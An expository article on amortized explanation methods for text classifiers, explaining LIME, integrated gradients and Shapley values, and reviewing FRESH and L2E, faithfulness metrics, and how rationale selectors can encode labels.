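# Training Rationale Extractors on Attribution Explanations from LIME, Integrated Gradients and Similar Methods

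## Attribution scores, rationales and learned explainers

A neural text classifier reads a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each possible label, but this output doesn't show which tokens mattered. Attribution methods try to show this by using a fixed procedure to score each token's contribution to one prediction. Three widely used methods are LIME, integrated gradients and Shapley values. They work post hoc, meaning that they explain a classifier that has already been trained, without changing it. They can also require a lot of computation, since one explanation can take anything from a few dozen runs of the classifier to more than ten thousand.

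One way to reduce this computation is to compute the scores once for a large set of texts, then train a second network to predict them from the text. That network can explain a new prediction in one pass. This approach is called amortization because a single training phase replaces the lengthy computation for each input. Here, the attribution method is called the teacher, the second network is the learned explainer, and the classifier or language model whose predictions need explaining is the task model. Some systems first reduce the teacher's scores to a yes or no for each token. These marks are called pseudo-labels because no human annotator wrote them. The value of a learned explainer depends first on what its teacher's scores measure.

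### Three ways to score a token

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) for a task model that one can query but not look inside. The procedure writes the text as a vector of ones, one entry per distinct word. It makes $N$ masked copies by switching randomly chosen entries to 0, which deletes the corresponding words, and runs the task model $f$ on every copy. A copy $z$ that has lost few words counts for more than one that has lost many. Its proximity weight is

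$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\right),$$

where $D$ is a distance (cosine distance for text) and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls off. LIME then fits a linear model $g$ to the outputs by minimising

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2,$$

with $z'$ standing for the copy's vector of ones and zeros. A word's coefficient in $g$ is its score. To keep the result readable, Ribeiro and his co-authors let only $K$ words have a nonzero coefficient.

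LIME runs the task model $f$ once per masked copy. "Why Should I Trust You?", the LIME paper, reports that explaining a prediction of a random forest of 1,000 trees with $N$ = 5,000 masked copies took under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining one prediction of Inception, an image network, took around ten minutes. It also acknowledges that if $f$ is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

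Integrated gradients needs more access to the task model and far fewer runs. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, begin from the plain gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one nudges an input feature. It is cheap to compute, but it fails wherever the output has levelled off. Their example is $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)$ is $u$ for positive $u$ and 0 otherwise. Between $x=0$ and $x=2$ the output climbs from 0 to 1, yet at $x=2$ the curve is flat, so the only feature there is gets no credit. The repair is to pick a baseline input $\bar{x}$ that stands for the absence of any signal, move in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, and average the gradient along the way:

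$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\bar{x} + \alpha(x-\bar{x}))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

In practice a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points replaces the integral:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f\left(\bar{x} + \frac{k}{m}(x-\bar{x})\right)}{\partial x_i}.$$

For text, $x$ holds the tokens' embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network uses in place of words, and a token's score is the sum of its numbers' scores. Sundararajan et al. recommend the all-zero embedding as the baseline, although it corresponds to no actual word. The scores should sum to $f(x) - f(\bar{x})$, a property they call completeness, so one can check whether $m$ was large enough by comparing the sum with this difference. Sundararajan et al. found 20 to 300 steps enough to bring the two within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a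 translation network.

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, make them the common standard for a whole family of attribution methods, LIME included. Let $F$ be the set of $n$ features and $f(S)$ the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. The score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\}) - f(S)\bigr].$$

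The bracketed term is what feature $i$ adds to a group that lacks it. The factor in front turns the sum into an average over all $n!$ orders in which the features could be added. Lundberg and Lee show that these are the only additive scores that meet three conditions: the scores account for the whole output, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. They also show that LIME's regression returns these values under one particular choice of weights, which differs from LIME's own.

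An exact calculation needs the model's output for all $2^n$ subsets of $n$ tokens, which is over a million subsets for a text of 20 tokens. Practitioners instead draw a few random orders, add the tokens one at a time, and average the change in output from adding each token. This takes about $n$ runs per order. Schwarzenberg, Feldhus and Möller (2021), in *Efficient Explanations from Empirical Explainers*, count 10,240 passes through the task model for 20 orders and an input of 512 tokens. By their count, integrated gradients with 20 steps takes 40 passes, forward and backward together, and a learned explainer takes one pass through a network about the size of the task model.

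### A two-word example

Take a toy sentiment model that outputs 1 if either "great" or "superb" appears in a review and 0 if neither does. Let $x_1$ be 1 when "great" is present and $x_2$ be 1 when "superb" is. Then

$$f = 1 - (1-x_1)(1-x_2).$$

For a review with both words, the gradient of the output with respect to "great" is $1-x_2$, which is 0 at the full input, and the gradient for "superb" is also 0. The plain gradient therefore gives both words a score of 0, even though deleting both would change the output from 1 to 0.

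Integrated gradients from an all-zero baseline does better. When both variables equal $\alpha$ along the path, the gradient for each word is $1-\alpha$, which averages 0.5 between 0 and 1. Each word therefore scores 0.5, and the two scores add up to the full change in output. The sampled formula gives slightly lower scores, with each word scoring 0.475 at 20 steps. With a single step, it uses only the gradient at the full input, so both words score zero, as they do with the plain gradient.

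For a LIME-style fit there are just four maskings, with outputs 0 (both words gone), 1, 1 and 1. Give them equal weight, allow a constant term, and least squares yields $g = 0.25 + 0.5\,z_1 + 0.5\,z_2$. Again 0.5 per word. But $g$ misses the true output by 0.25 at every one of the four maskings, because a sum of two separate contributions cannot express "either one is enough". The weights matter too. Halve the weight for every missing word, as a stand-in for LIME's proximity weight, and the scores drop to one third each; make the weight fall off ever faster and they approach zero, back where the plain gradient was. (Both methods have other known distortions.)

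Shapley values also give the round figure, 0.5. "Great" contributes 1 when it is added first and 0 when it is added second, and its Shapley value is the average of the two.

The methods can also agree outside toy examples. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) reports experiments in which, for sufficiently smooth image models, LIME's scores were similar to integrated gradients summed over the same patches. But agreement isn't guaranteed. Sundararajan and his co-authors give the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a zero baseline and the input $x_1=1$, $x_2=3$. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output to $x_1$, the variable that sets the minimum, while Shapley values split it evenly, and they call a preference between the two "somewhat subjective". Choosing a teacher therefore also means choosing a definition of "contribution", which the learned explainer will learn from it.

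### Rationales, and why they are hard to learn

A rationale is a subset of the input tokens offered as the reason for a prediction. One can make a rationale by keeping the $k$ tokens with the highest attribution scores, or by training a network, called a rationale extractor, to choose the tokens. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) trains an extractor and requires the selected text to be short and to yield, on its own, nearly the same prediction as the full text.

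Their system has two networks. The generator reads the text $x$ and gives each word a probability of selection, from which the program draws a string $z$ of zeros and ones. The encoder sees only the selected words and must predict the target $y$. Later writers call such a pair a select-then-predict model. Both networks train together on the cost

$$\|\mathrm{enc}(z,x) - y\|^2 + \lambda_1\|z\| + \lambda_2\sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|,$$

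which charges for prediction error, for the number of words selected, and for breaks between them, so that the selection tends to form phrases. Nobody marks any words in the training data. Lei and his co-authors trained the pair on beer reviews with star ratings for separate aspects of the beer. For appearance, 96.3% of the words it selected lay in sentences that annotators had assigned to appearance, against 80.6% for a baseline that used attention, the weights a network itself puts on its input tokens.

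A rationale extractor can therefore be trained without token labels, but training is awkward because selecting words is a discrete choice. Wu (2022), in *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing*, points out that the gradient of picking the highest-scoring option is zero almost everywhere and undefined elsewhere. A small change in the generator's scores usually leaves the selection unchanged, so the gradient of the encoder's error doesn't show which words would have been better. Averaging the loss over every possible selection would restore a usable gradient, but a review of 145 words, about the average in the beer data, has $2^{145}$ selections. Lei and his co-authors instead sample a few selections and estimate the gradient from those. Wu also describes two alternatives, using a substitute gradient on the backward pass or replacing the discrete choice with a smooth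 approximation.

The two networks also depend on each other. The generator learns which words are useful only through an encoder that can already use them, and the encoder can learn only from the words the generator passes to it. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) calls this a "chicken and egg" dilemma. In *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets with human-marked rationales, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) trained Lei's model both with and without those marks. On two of the datasets, one of reading comprehension and one of commonsense questions, training without marks degenerated, and the model's rationales had zero overlap with the human ones. The task scores hardly changed (0.648 against 0.655 with marks, and 0.476 against 0.477), so the failure could not have been detected from the predictions alone. On movie reviews, the version trained without marks agreed with the human rationales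 slightly better token by token (0.322 against 0.285), but did much worse on a measure that counts only passages overlapping a human-marked one by more than half (0.012 against 0.124).

Token labels remove most of the difficulty. Each token becomes a small classification problem with an ordinary gradient, and the extractor can learn before the predictor is competent. Human labels are expensive, though, and they record what a person would have used, which may differ from what the task model used. Attribution scores are cheaper and at least concern the task model.

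### Faithfulness, plausibility and stability

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that earlier papers often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its prediction. They imagine a judge who sees a model's forecast of reoffending with an explanation that is persuasive but wrong about the model, and suggest that this may be the worst case. They therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgement or human-marked rationales. They also want faithfulness measured in degrees, because every explanation simplifies, so a determined critic can find a counterexample to any method and a verdict of "not faithful" carries little information.

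ERASER offers two such graded measures. Write $m(x)_j$ for the probability that the task model gives to its predicted label $j$ on input $x$, and $r$ for the rationale. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x\setminus r)_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j .$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability after deleting the rationale, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is the drop after deleting everything except the rationale, so a low value is good, although the name suggests the opposite. In the two-word example, the rationale "great" has a sufficiency of 0, which is perfect, and a comprehensiveness of 0, which is the worst value short of a negative one, because "superb" alone is enough to maintain the prediction. Only the rationale with both words does well on both measures. For methods that return scores instead of a subset, DeYoung et al. delete or keep the top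 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens in turn and average the results.

Their results on movie reviews show that a method can rank high on faithfulness and low on agreement with people. LIME's scores had a comprehensiveness, the measure of faithfulness, of 0.187, against 0.142 for the plain gradient, 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random scores. The three methods ranked in the opposite order on agreement with the words that people had marked. Attention scored 0.417, the gradient 0.385 and LIME 0.280, which was only slightly above the 0.259 for random scores. On two other datasets, LIME came first on both measures.

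These numbers warrant some caution because deleting words produces text unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan et al. had already warned, about images, that the model's score may drop merely because the input is unfamiliar. The measures may also favor LIME, since they delete words, as LIME does to compute its attribution scores.

Stability, the similarity of explanations for similar inputs, has a looser connection to faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg trace the connection to an assumption that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if it reasons similarly about them. If that is right, an explainer whose explanations differ when the input and output barely change must be unfaithful on at least one of those inputs. They add that the test is hard to apply to text, which can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. *S-LIME* (2021) uses "stability" to mean that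 repeated runs on the same input agree. LIME often fails this test because it draws its masked copies of the input at random. A learned explainer with no random step always passes, even if its scores are wrong.

### What the student imitates

Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another. In work on explanations, these outputs may be the task model's predictions, another extractor's selections, or an attribution method's scores.

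*Model Distillation for Faithful Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze, 2022) distils the predictions of three neural networks that assign diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital discharge notes. It trains simple linear models on word counts to reproduce the networks' probabilities, and the linear coefficients show which phrases count towards a code. The imitation is fairly close, with a rank correlation between linear model and network of 0.74 to 0.84 on held-out notes. But the coefficients explain the linear model, and two models can agree on their outputs for different reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg list the view that models make the same predictions only if they reach them in the same way among the field's unproven assumptions. They cite models that other researchers trained to copy a classifier's decisions while yielding different explanations.

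L2X, the method of *Learning to Explain* (2018), also imitates predictions, although the trained selector closely resembles a learned explainer. *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) describes L2X's objective as training a selector to pick a fixed number of features so that a predictor given only those features matches the output of a fixed classifier. After training, the selector explains an input in one forward pass, and no attribution scores are used to train it.

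*Learn from A Rationalist* trains a small rationale extractor partly on the selections of an already trained one. Explanation regularisation, as Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) describe it in *ER-TEST*, instead aims to help the task model generalise better. It adds a term to that model's training loss that pulls its rationales towards human ones.

A student can also learn the scores themselves. It sees the text and learns to output, for each token, the number that LIME or integrated gradients would have given it. Schwarzenberg et al. train such a student by minimising the squared difference between its scores and the teacher's. This is easier than training Lei's model, because there is no discrete selection to differentiate through and no second network to train jointly. However, the student depends on the quality of its labels. Schwarzenberg et al. say that the evidence for its faithfulness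 is empirical, and that it is limited by the teacher's own faithfulness. If the teacher in the two-word example were the plain gradient, a student that copied it perfectly would give both "great" and "superb" a score of 0.

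## FRESH: saliency scores as labels for a select-then-predict classifier

*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2020) introduces FRESH (Faithful Rationale Extraction from Saliency tHresholding, where saliency means attribution scores). FRESH scores the tokens of each text using an ordinary classifier, cuts the text down to a high-scoring extract, and trains a new classifier on the extracts. Errors in the scores do less harm here than in a student model that copies the scores. Poor scores make the new classifier less accurate, but it still can't use any words outside the extract.

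### From scores to extracts

Jain and colleagues first fine-tune BERT, a pretrained language model, on the full texts and their labels. They call the result the support model and use it only to score tokens. Their method allows any scorer, whether or not its scores are faithful. They name LIME as an option but tested only gradients and attention, which take little compute. A token's attention score is the attention weight from BERT's special start token to that token in the second-to-last layer, averaged over the layer's attention heads.

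The scores then have to become a yes or no for each token. Write $s_1,\dots,s_n$ for the scores of a text with $n$ tokens, and $k$ for the number of tokens to keep. The top-$k$ rule keeps the $k$ highest-scoring tokens wherever they stand. The span rule keeps the run of $k$ neighbouring tokens with the highest total, which starts at position

$$j^* = \arg\max_{j} \sum_{i=j}^{j+k-1} s_i .$$

For example, the words in the review "slow start but amazing acting and script" might have the invented scores 0.20, 0.02, 0.06, 0.38, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.14. With $k = 3$, top-$k$ keeps "slow", "amazing" and "acting". The three-word span with the highest total score is "but amazing acting", at 0.60. The span reads more naturally but omits "slow", the only complaint in the review.

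Jain and colleagues set $k$ as a percentage of each text's length. For the three datasets where people had marked rationales, they used the average rationale length, rounded to the nearest ten percent. This gave 10% for Evidence Inference (abstracts of medical trials), 20% for MultiRC (reading comprehension) and 30% for Movies (long film reviews). They chose 20% for both AG News (classifying news items by topic) and SST (single sentences from film reviews). SST sentences average 17 tokens, so a typical extract is three or four tokens long.

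The FRESH paper also tests a global version, in which the whole dataset shares one budget of tokens and a text with many high scores gets a longer extract. It reports no significant difference from the fixed share, but its p-values are consistent with this only for top-$k$. With spans, the global version did worse at the 5% level in five of ten comparisons, by as much as four points.

The extractor can be one of these two rules, which Jain and colleagues apply to the scores of each new text. It can also be a learned explainer, a BERT tagger that predicts from the text whether the rule would keep each token. The tagger is trained on the rule's decisions on the training texts, which serve as pseudo-labels. The new classifier, also built on BERT, is then trained and tested only on extracts (plus the full question, for MultiRC and Evidence Inference).

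### What the extracts cost in accuracy

The table gives the average macro F1 (the mean of the per-class F1 scores) for the full-text classifier and for classifiers that see only extracts. Each percentage is the share of the text that the extract keeps.

| Classifier sees | SST (20%) | AG News (20%) | Evidence Inference (10%) | Movies (30%) | MultiRC (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | .90 | .94 | .73 | .95 | .68 |
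| Lei and colleagues, span | .71 | .87 | .53 | .83 | .62 |
| Lei and colleagues, top-$k$ | .74 | .92 | .47 | .87 | .64 |
| FRESH, gradient, span | .70 | .85 | .67 | .94 | .67 |
| FRESH, gradient, top-$k$ | .68 | .86 | .62 | .93 | .66 |
| FRESH, attention, span | .81 | .88 | .68 | .93 | .63 |
| FRESH, attention, top-$k$ | .81 | .91 | .66 | .94 | .63 |

With the better scorer, FRESH loses about one point on Movies and MultiRC and nine on SST. On average, it beats the jointly trained pair of Lei and colleagues on every dataset except AG News, where the two score about the same. The comparison is reasonably fair, since Jain and colleagues rebuilt Lei's model on BERT and tried 20 settings of its two penalty weights, which FRESH doesn't need.

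The spread over random seeds is more informative than the averages. On SST, Lei's jointly trained model with top-$k$ ranged from .47 to .84, while FRESH with attention ranged from .80 to .82. Lei's best run therefore beat every run of FRESH, and FRESH's average was higher because it had no bad runs. Another jointly trained model, with a smooth relaxation in place of sampling, ranged from .18 to .78 on AG News with spans. FRESH varied more on Evidence Inference, where the attention version with spans ranged from .59 to .73.

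The choice of scorer mattered more than the choice between top-$k$ and span. Attention beat the gradient by at least eleven points on SST but lost to it by three or four on MultiRC. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, ran FRESH with more scorers, including integrated gradients, always applying the rules directly to the scores. On SST, with 20% of each text kept, integrated gradients scored 76.8, compared with 90.1 for the full text. Plain attention scored 81.1, DeepLift (which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input) 84.4, and attention multiplied by its gradient 87.7. On IMDB, another set of film reviews, they kept only 2% of each text. Integrated gradients fell to 59.7 there, while attention multiplied by its gradient scored 87.9.

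It would be a mistake to read this as a ranking by faithfulness. The F1 score measures whether a new classifier can do its job with the chosen tokens. A scorer could find exactly the odd tokens on which the support model relied and still come last, because those tokens are of little use to anyone else. Chrysostomou and Aletras had expected scorers with good sufficiency and comprehensiveness to give good FRESH classifiers, and only 4 of their 36 correlations reached significance. (With so few scorers behind each correlation, only a nearly perfect one could have, so a weaker link may still exist.)

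FRESH seems to lose little performance on long reviews. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) reports that a FRESH classifier using DeepLift scored 97.1 on Yelp reviews, slightly above the full-text model's 96.9. FRESH can lose much more when the test domain differs from the training domain. When Chrysostomou and Aletras trained on Yelp and tested on SST, the full-text model scored 86.8 and FRESH with scaled attention scored 59.3.

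### The tagger, and labels from people

The tagger is the part of FRESH that comes closest to imitating an attribution method. Jain and colleagues report that training it on the pseudo-labels did not improve results over using the scores directly. This isn't surprising, because a perfect tagger would reproduce the rule's extracts, so the new classifier would perform the same.

A tagger could save the computation needed to score each new text. It would save almost none with attention, which takes one forward pass, or with gradients, which take a forward and a backward pass, because the tagger needs a forward pass of its own. It would save almost all of the computation with LIME, which runs the model on thousands of masked copies of each text, but Jain and colleagues didn't run that experiment. FRESH therefore shows that attribution scores can serve as token labels, but not how well a network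 learns them when they require heavy computation.

Jain and colleagues also trained the tagger on human rationales for 0, 20, 50 or 100% of the training texts, alongside the pseudo-labels. On Evidence Inference, the human rationales helped FRESH slightly and Lei's model considerably, though Lei's model still varied a lot between runs. Neither model improved on MultiRC.

The MultiRC result is odd because human rationales do contain useful information there. In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) trained a BERT classifier on full texts, and its accuracy rose from 68% to 74% when they fed it only the human-marked text. Removing about 40% of the marked tokens eliminated this gain, while adding as many irrelevant tokens did much less harm. An ordinary tagging loss penalizes missed and superfluous tokens equally, even though missed tokens hurt the classifier more. About a quarter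 of the rationales were also useless or harmful to the classifier. Carton and colleagues changed the training objective to account for both problems and gained 3% on MultiRC. Missed tokens are presumably also more harmful in pseudo-labels, which would favor a large $k$.

### People in the classifier's place

Jain and colleagues also gave people the new classifier's task. For 100 test texts each from Movies and MultiRC, three crowdworkers read an extract, chose a label, and rated their confidence and how readable the extract was.

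On Movies, readers chose the right label for 92% of the FRESH spans, compared with 88% for spans from Lei's model, 99% for human rationales and 84% for randomly placed spans. Nearly a third of a long film review is usually enough to reveal the verdict, whichever part is shown. On MultiRC, readers were right for 69% of the FRESH spans, 65% of the random spans and 87% of the human rationales, but with 100 texts a gap of four points could easily be chance. Readers showed a clearer preference for spans over scattered tokens, rating FRESH spans on MultiRC 3.68 out of 5 for readability and the top-$k$ extracts 2.50.

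The extracts are readable, at least as spans, but on MultiRC they are hardly more informative to people than randomly chosen text. Jain and colleagues treat plausibility as a secondary aim and base their main claim on faithfulness.

### What "by construction" covers

FRESH computes its prediction as $\hat{y} = \mathrm{pred}(\mathrm{ext}(x))$, where ext is the extractor and pred is the new classifier. Since pred receives only the extract, the extract contains every token that pred could have used, however complex pred is and however bad the scores are. In that sense the explanation is faithful by construction, and confirming this doesn't require a deletion test.

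The guarantee doesn't extend to the support model, which is a different network. On SST the full-text classifier scores .90 and the best FRESH classifier .81, so the two must disagree on a fair number of sentences. FRESH can't explain why a classifier already in use rejected an application. It can only replace that classifier with one that shows which text it was given. FRESH also can't detect whether the scores misrepresent the support model.

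Even for the new classifier, the extract shows only which tokens were available, not how the classifier used them. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) claims too much when it describes select-then-predict models as ensuring that the selected words were responsible for the classification. Movie reviews average 728 tokens, so a 30% extract has more than 200, and the prediction may depend on only three of them. Jain and colleagues are more careful, conceding that they don't clearly understand how pred uses the rationale and that FRESH can't readily explain why the extractor chose it.

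That last concession is the most serious. The extractor reads the whole text, or uses scores computed from it, so changing a word the user never sees may change the extract and therefore the prediction.

### Selections that encode the label

In the worst case, the extractor predicts the label itself and encodes it in its choice of tokens. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme example using L2X, which trains a selector together with its predictor. When the selector could reveal only one pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, the predictor still got 96% of the digits right. One pixel doesn't hold that much information about a digit, so the selector had in effect classified the image and encoded the result in which pixel it picked.

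Jethani and colleagues prove that joint training favors such codes when the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and the training objective penalizes each selected feature. The best solution then selects at most one feature per input, because the position of that feature is enough to identify the class.

They also show that joint training leaves out features that only determine which other features matter. In their example, the label depends on $x_1$ to $x_8$ if $x_{11}$ is zero or more, and on $x_4$ to $x_{10}$ otherwise. The selector uses $x_{11}$ to select the right group, and the predictor identifies the case from the group it receives. So $x_{11}$ never appears in an explanation, although it matters for every input. A medical counterpart would be a blood test for heart damage that determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is the better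 guide to a patient's risk. FRESH with a gradient scorer could also leave out $x_{11}$, but for a different reason. The gradient with respect to $x_{11}$ is zero away from the switching point, because a small change there has no effect.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, describe the same weakness in text classifiers. They call an explanation a Trojan if it encodes the label in a way that a reader wouldn't think to check, such as the position of the highlighted words or the number of commas among them. They also describe a less obvious failure, the dominant selector. In their example, a film review calls a movie about the history of Iran interesting and its short length disappointing. The selector predicts "negative" because of the word "Iran", a prejudice from its training data, but passes only "disappointed" to the predictor,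 which then returns "negative". A reader would think the model had simply misjudged "disappointed" and wouldn't see that "Iran" caused the prediction.

Both failures fit the definition of a faithful rationale, since the predictor really did receive only the highlighted words.

### How far separate training helps

In L2X, a code can develop because training rewards the selector whenever the predictor reads the code correctly. In FRESH, the support model and the scorer are complete before the new classifier exists and receive no error signal from it, so training doesn't push them towards an arbitrary code like the pixel positions. The fixed $k$ also prevents the extractor from signalling through the number of tokens. If the classifier gets the extract as a separate short text, as Jain and colleagues describe, it also has no information about where the tokens stood in the original.

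To test how much the selection itself reveals about the model's decision, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a small network to predict that decision from the pattern of selected and unselected positions, without the words. On SST, where chance is 50, the network scored 52.2 for FRESH and 59.7 for Lei's model. On AG News, where chance is 25, it scored 35.4 and 41.4. FRESH's selections revealed less on four of the five datasets with results for both models. The exception was Evidence Inference, where the network scored 38.9 for FRESH and 33.5 for Lei's model. In a second test, they predicted the decision from only the number of tokens and the counts of punctuation marks and capital letters. Taking these features from the extract instead of the full text raised the score by one to four points for FRESH and four to seven for Lei's model.

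These figures are hard to interpret on their own. The pattern has one entry per token, so it also reveals the length of the text, which may differ between news topics. Jacovi and Goldberg say that the result doesn't prove that the predictor uses the signal, only that nothing guarantees it won't. Still, the difference is in the direction one would expect if separate training closes part of the channel.

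FRESH still has a problem, because its new classifier trains on the selections and can learn any code they contain. Jethani and colleagues raise the same objection to ROAR, an evaluation method that removes features from the input and retrains a model on what remains.

A small invented example shows how this can happen without any arbitrary code. Suppose that 100 training reviews contain the word "great", 70 of them positive and 30 negative, and that each extract is one word long. The scorer favors words that contribute to the support model's own prediction, as gradient scorers usually do. It picks "great" in all 70 positive reviews. It picks something like "dull" in 25 of the negative ones and "great" in the other 5, where no other word scores higher. The new classifier is therefore trained on 75 extracts of "great", 70 of them labeled positive, and learns to predict positive with 93% confidence.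 The word's presence in a review would justify only 70%. The other 23 points come from the scorer's choice of the word, which depends on the support model's prediction from the full review.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turn this into a definition. An explanation encodes the label if the identity of the selected inputs has predictive power beyond their values. In symbols, with $x_S$ for the values of the selected inputs $S$, it encodes if

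$$P(y \mid x_S,\ \text{selection} = S) \neq P(y \mid x_S).$$

In the example, the left side is 0.93 and the right side is 0.70. By this standard, FRESH with such a scorer encodes, even though the two parts were never trained together.

Jethani and colleagues propose a check that FRESH could adopt. Their evaluator, EVAL-X, learns to predict the label from random subsets that include each feature with probability one half. Since these subsets don't depend on the input, the evaluator can't learn a code from them, and it approximates the right-hand side of the inequality. Explanations on which its accuracy is low are suspect. Its accuracy should be very low on the single-pixel explanations. The "great" and "dull" case is harder to catch, because an evaluator that gives "positive" a probability of only 70% still predicts it, so its accuracy barely drops.

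*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) confirms that the check has this gap. One of its tests uses explanations built solely to signal a chosen label, from tokens that occur more often with that label than with others. On Movies, EVAL-X reached 83.7% accuracy from ten such tokens, which is high enough to pass the check. The tokens predict the label, but they weren't selected because a model relied on them.

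A stricter remedy is to hide the full text from the selector. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) does this with SUWR, a method that picks features one at a time without access to the full set, so it can't classify the whole input first and then choose its evidence. FRESH can't work this way because an attribution method needs the full input and the model's output to assign any scores.

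Jacovi and Goldberg accept that the decision comes first and design their alternative accordingly. A classifier predicts from the full text, a selector looks for a highlight, and the highlight counts only if the same classifier makes the same prediction from it alone. This loses no accuracy, whereas by their count FRESH raises the error on SST by 90%. However, it supports a weaker claim, because the highlight is enough to support the decision but the decision may have depended on other words as well.

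## L2E: a network trained on LIME and five other attribution methods

FRESH left open how well a network can learn attribution scores that take heavy computation to produce. In *Learning to Explain* (2021), Situ, Zukerman and colleagues train such a network, L2E, on the outputs of LIME and five other methods. (The paper shares its main title with the 2018 paper on L2X.) L2E leaves the task model unchanged, so unlike FRESH it can explain a classifier that is already in use. Situ et al. claim that L2E is much faster than the six methods, about as faithful to the task model, and more stable. The gain in speed is hard to dispute, but the gain in stability is harder to interpret because a task model may itself treat similar texts differently.

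### Training on the teacher's output

Training follows the usual pattern of amortization. For each training text, the program runs the task model and then the teacher, and stores the text, the predicted label and the teacher's weights for that label. It then trains the student on stored examples drawn at random. To explain a new text, the student needs the task model's prediction as well as the text.

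The student needs that prediction because an attribution weight counts for or against a particular label. The word "great" is evidence for "positive" and against "negative", and the text alone doesn't specify which label the student should explain. Situ and colleagues add the predicted label to the start and end of the text, where the student's attention layers can use it.

The label is also the only information the student receives about how the task model processed a new text, with no probabilities, gradients or internal activations. If the task model reaches its label for an unusual reason, the student can detect that only from the words of the text.

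### Ranks and labels in place of weights

Situ and colleagues train the student on discretised weights, whereas Schwarzenberg and colleagues train theirs to predict the weights themselves by regression. One reason they give is that some teachers, including LIME, return weights that vary from run to run, and a regression student would fit that variation. They also point out that people can classify a text from highlighted words without seeing the weights, so the exact values may not matter to a reader. Both reasons are plausible, but the paper doesn't include a regression student for comparison, so its experiments don't show how much discretising helps.

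The first of their two alternatives keeps only the order of the tokens. Write $w_i$ for the teacher's weight on token $i$ and $v_i$ for the student's score. The ranking loss is

$$-\sum_{i<j} \log \frac{e^{v_k}}{e^{v_i}+e^{v_j}}, \qquad k = \arg\max_{k' \in \{i,j\}} |w_{k'}| .$$

For each pair of tokens, the fraction is the probability that the student assigns to the token with the larger absolute teacher weight. If the student scores all tokens equally, the loss for every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69.

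The paper's example is the sentence "This is a great movie", with weights 0.01, −0.01, 0.02, 0.9 and 0.06. Its five words form ten pairs. "Great" ranks higher in four of them, "movie" in three and "a" in two. In the last pair, "this" and "is" tie at an absolute value of 0.01, which the formula doesn't resolve. All pairs count equally, so six of the ten train the student on the order of four words that hardly matter. Taking the absolute value also discards the sign. A word with weight −0.9 would rank alongside "great", so the ranking student can't distinguish evidence for the label from evidence against it.

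The number of pairs grows with the square of the length, from 703 for a news item of 38 words to more than 221,000 for a film review of 666. Situ and colleagues therefore recommend ranking only for short texts where the fine order matters. Otherwise they recommend their second alternative, which turns the weights into five labels: high positive, low positive, neutral, low negative and high negative. The mean of the positive weights separates high from low on the positive side, and the mean of the negative weights does so on the negative side. The student then learns an ordinary five-way classification for each token, with the loss

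$$-\sum_i \log \Pr\bigl(h(w_i) \mid x, \hat{y}\bigr),$$

where $h(w_i)$ is the label made from the teacher's weight, $x$ the text and $\hat{y}$ the predicted label.

If the means are taken over the example sentence alone, the four positive weights average 0.2475, so "great" is high positive and "this", "a" and "movie" are low positive. "Is" has the only negative weight, which therefore equals the negative mean, and the paper doesn't specify whether a weight at the mean counts as high or low. The paper's figure for this sentence shows only a plus or a minus under each word, with the plus for "great" in red.

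The figure has no neutral word either. Neither the paper nor the README of its released code gives a rule for the neutral class. A follow-up, *Lifelong Explainer for Lifelong Learners* (Situ, Maruf and colleagues, 2021), labels a LIME weight neutral when it equals zero. If L2E uses the same rule, no word in the example is neutral. The rule would make sense for LIME when it is limited to $K$ words, since all the others then get exactly zero. Gradient scores are almost never exactly zero, so almost no words would be neutral with a gradient teacher.

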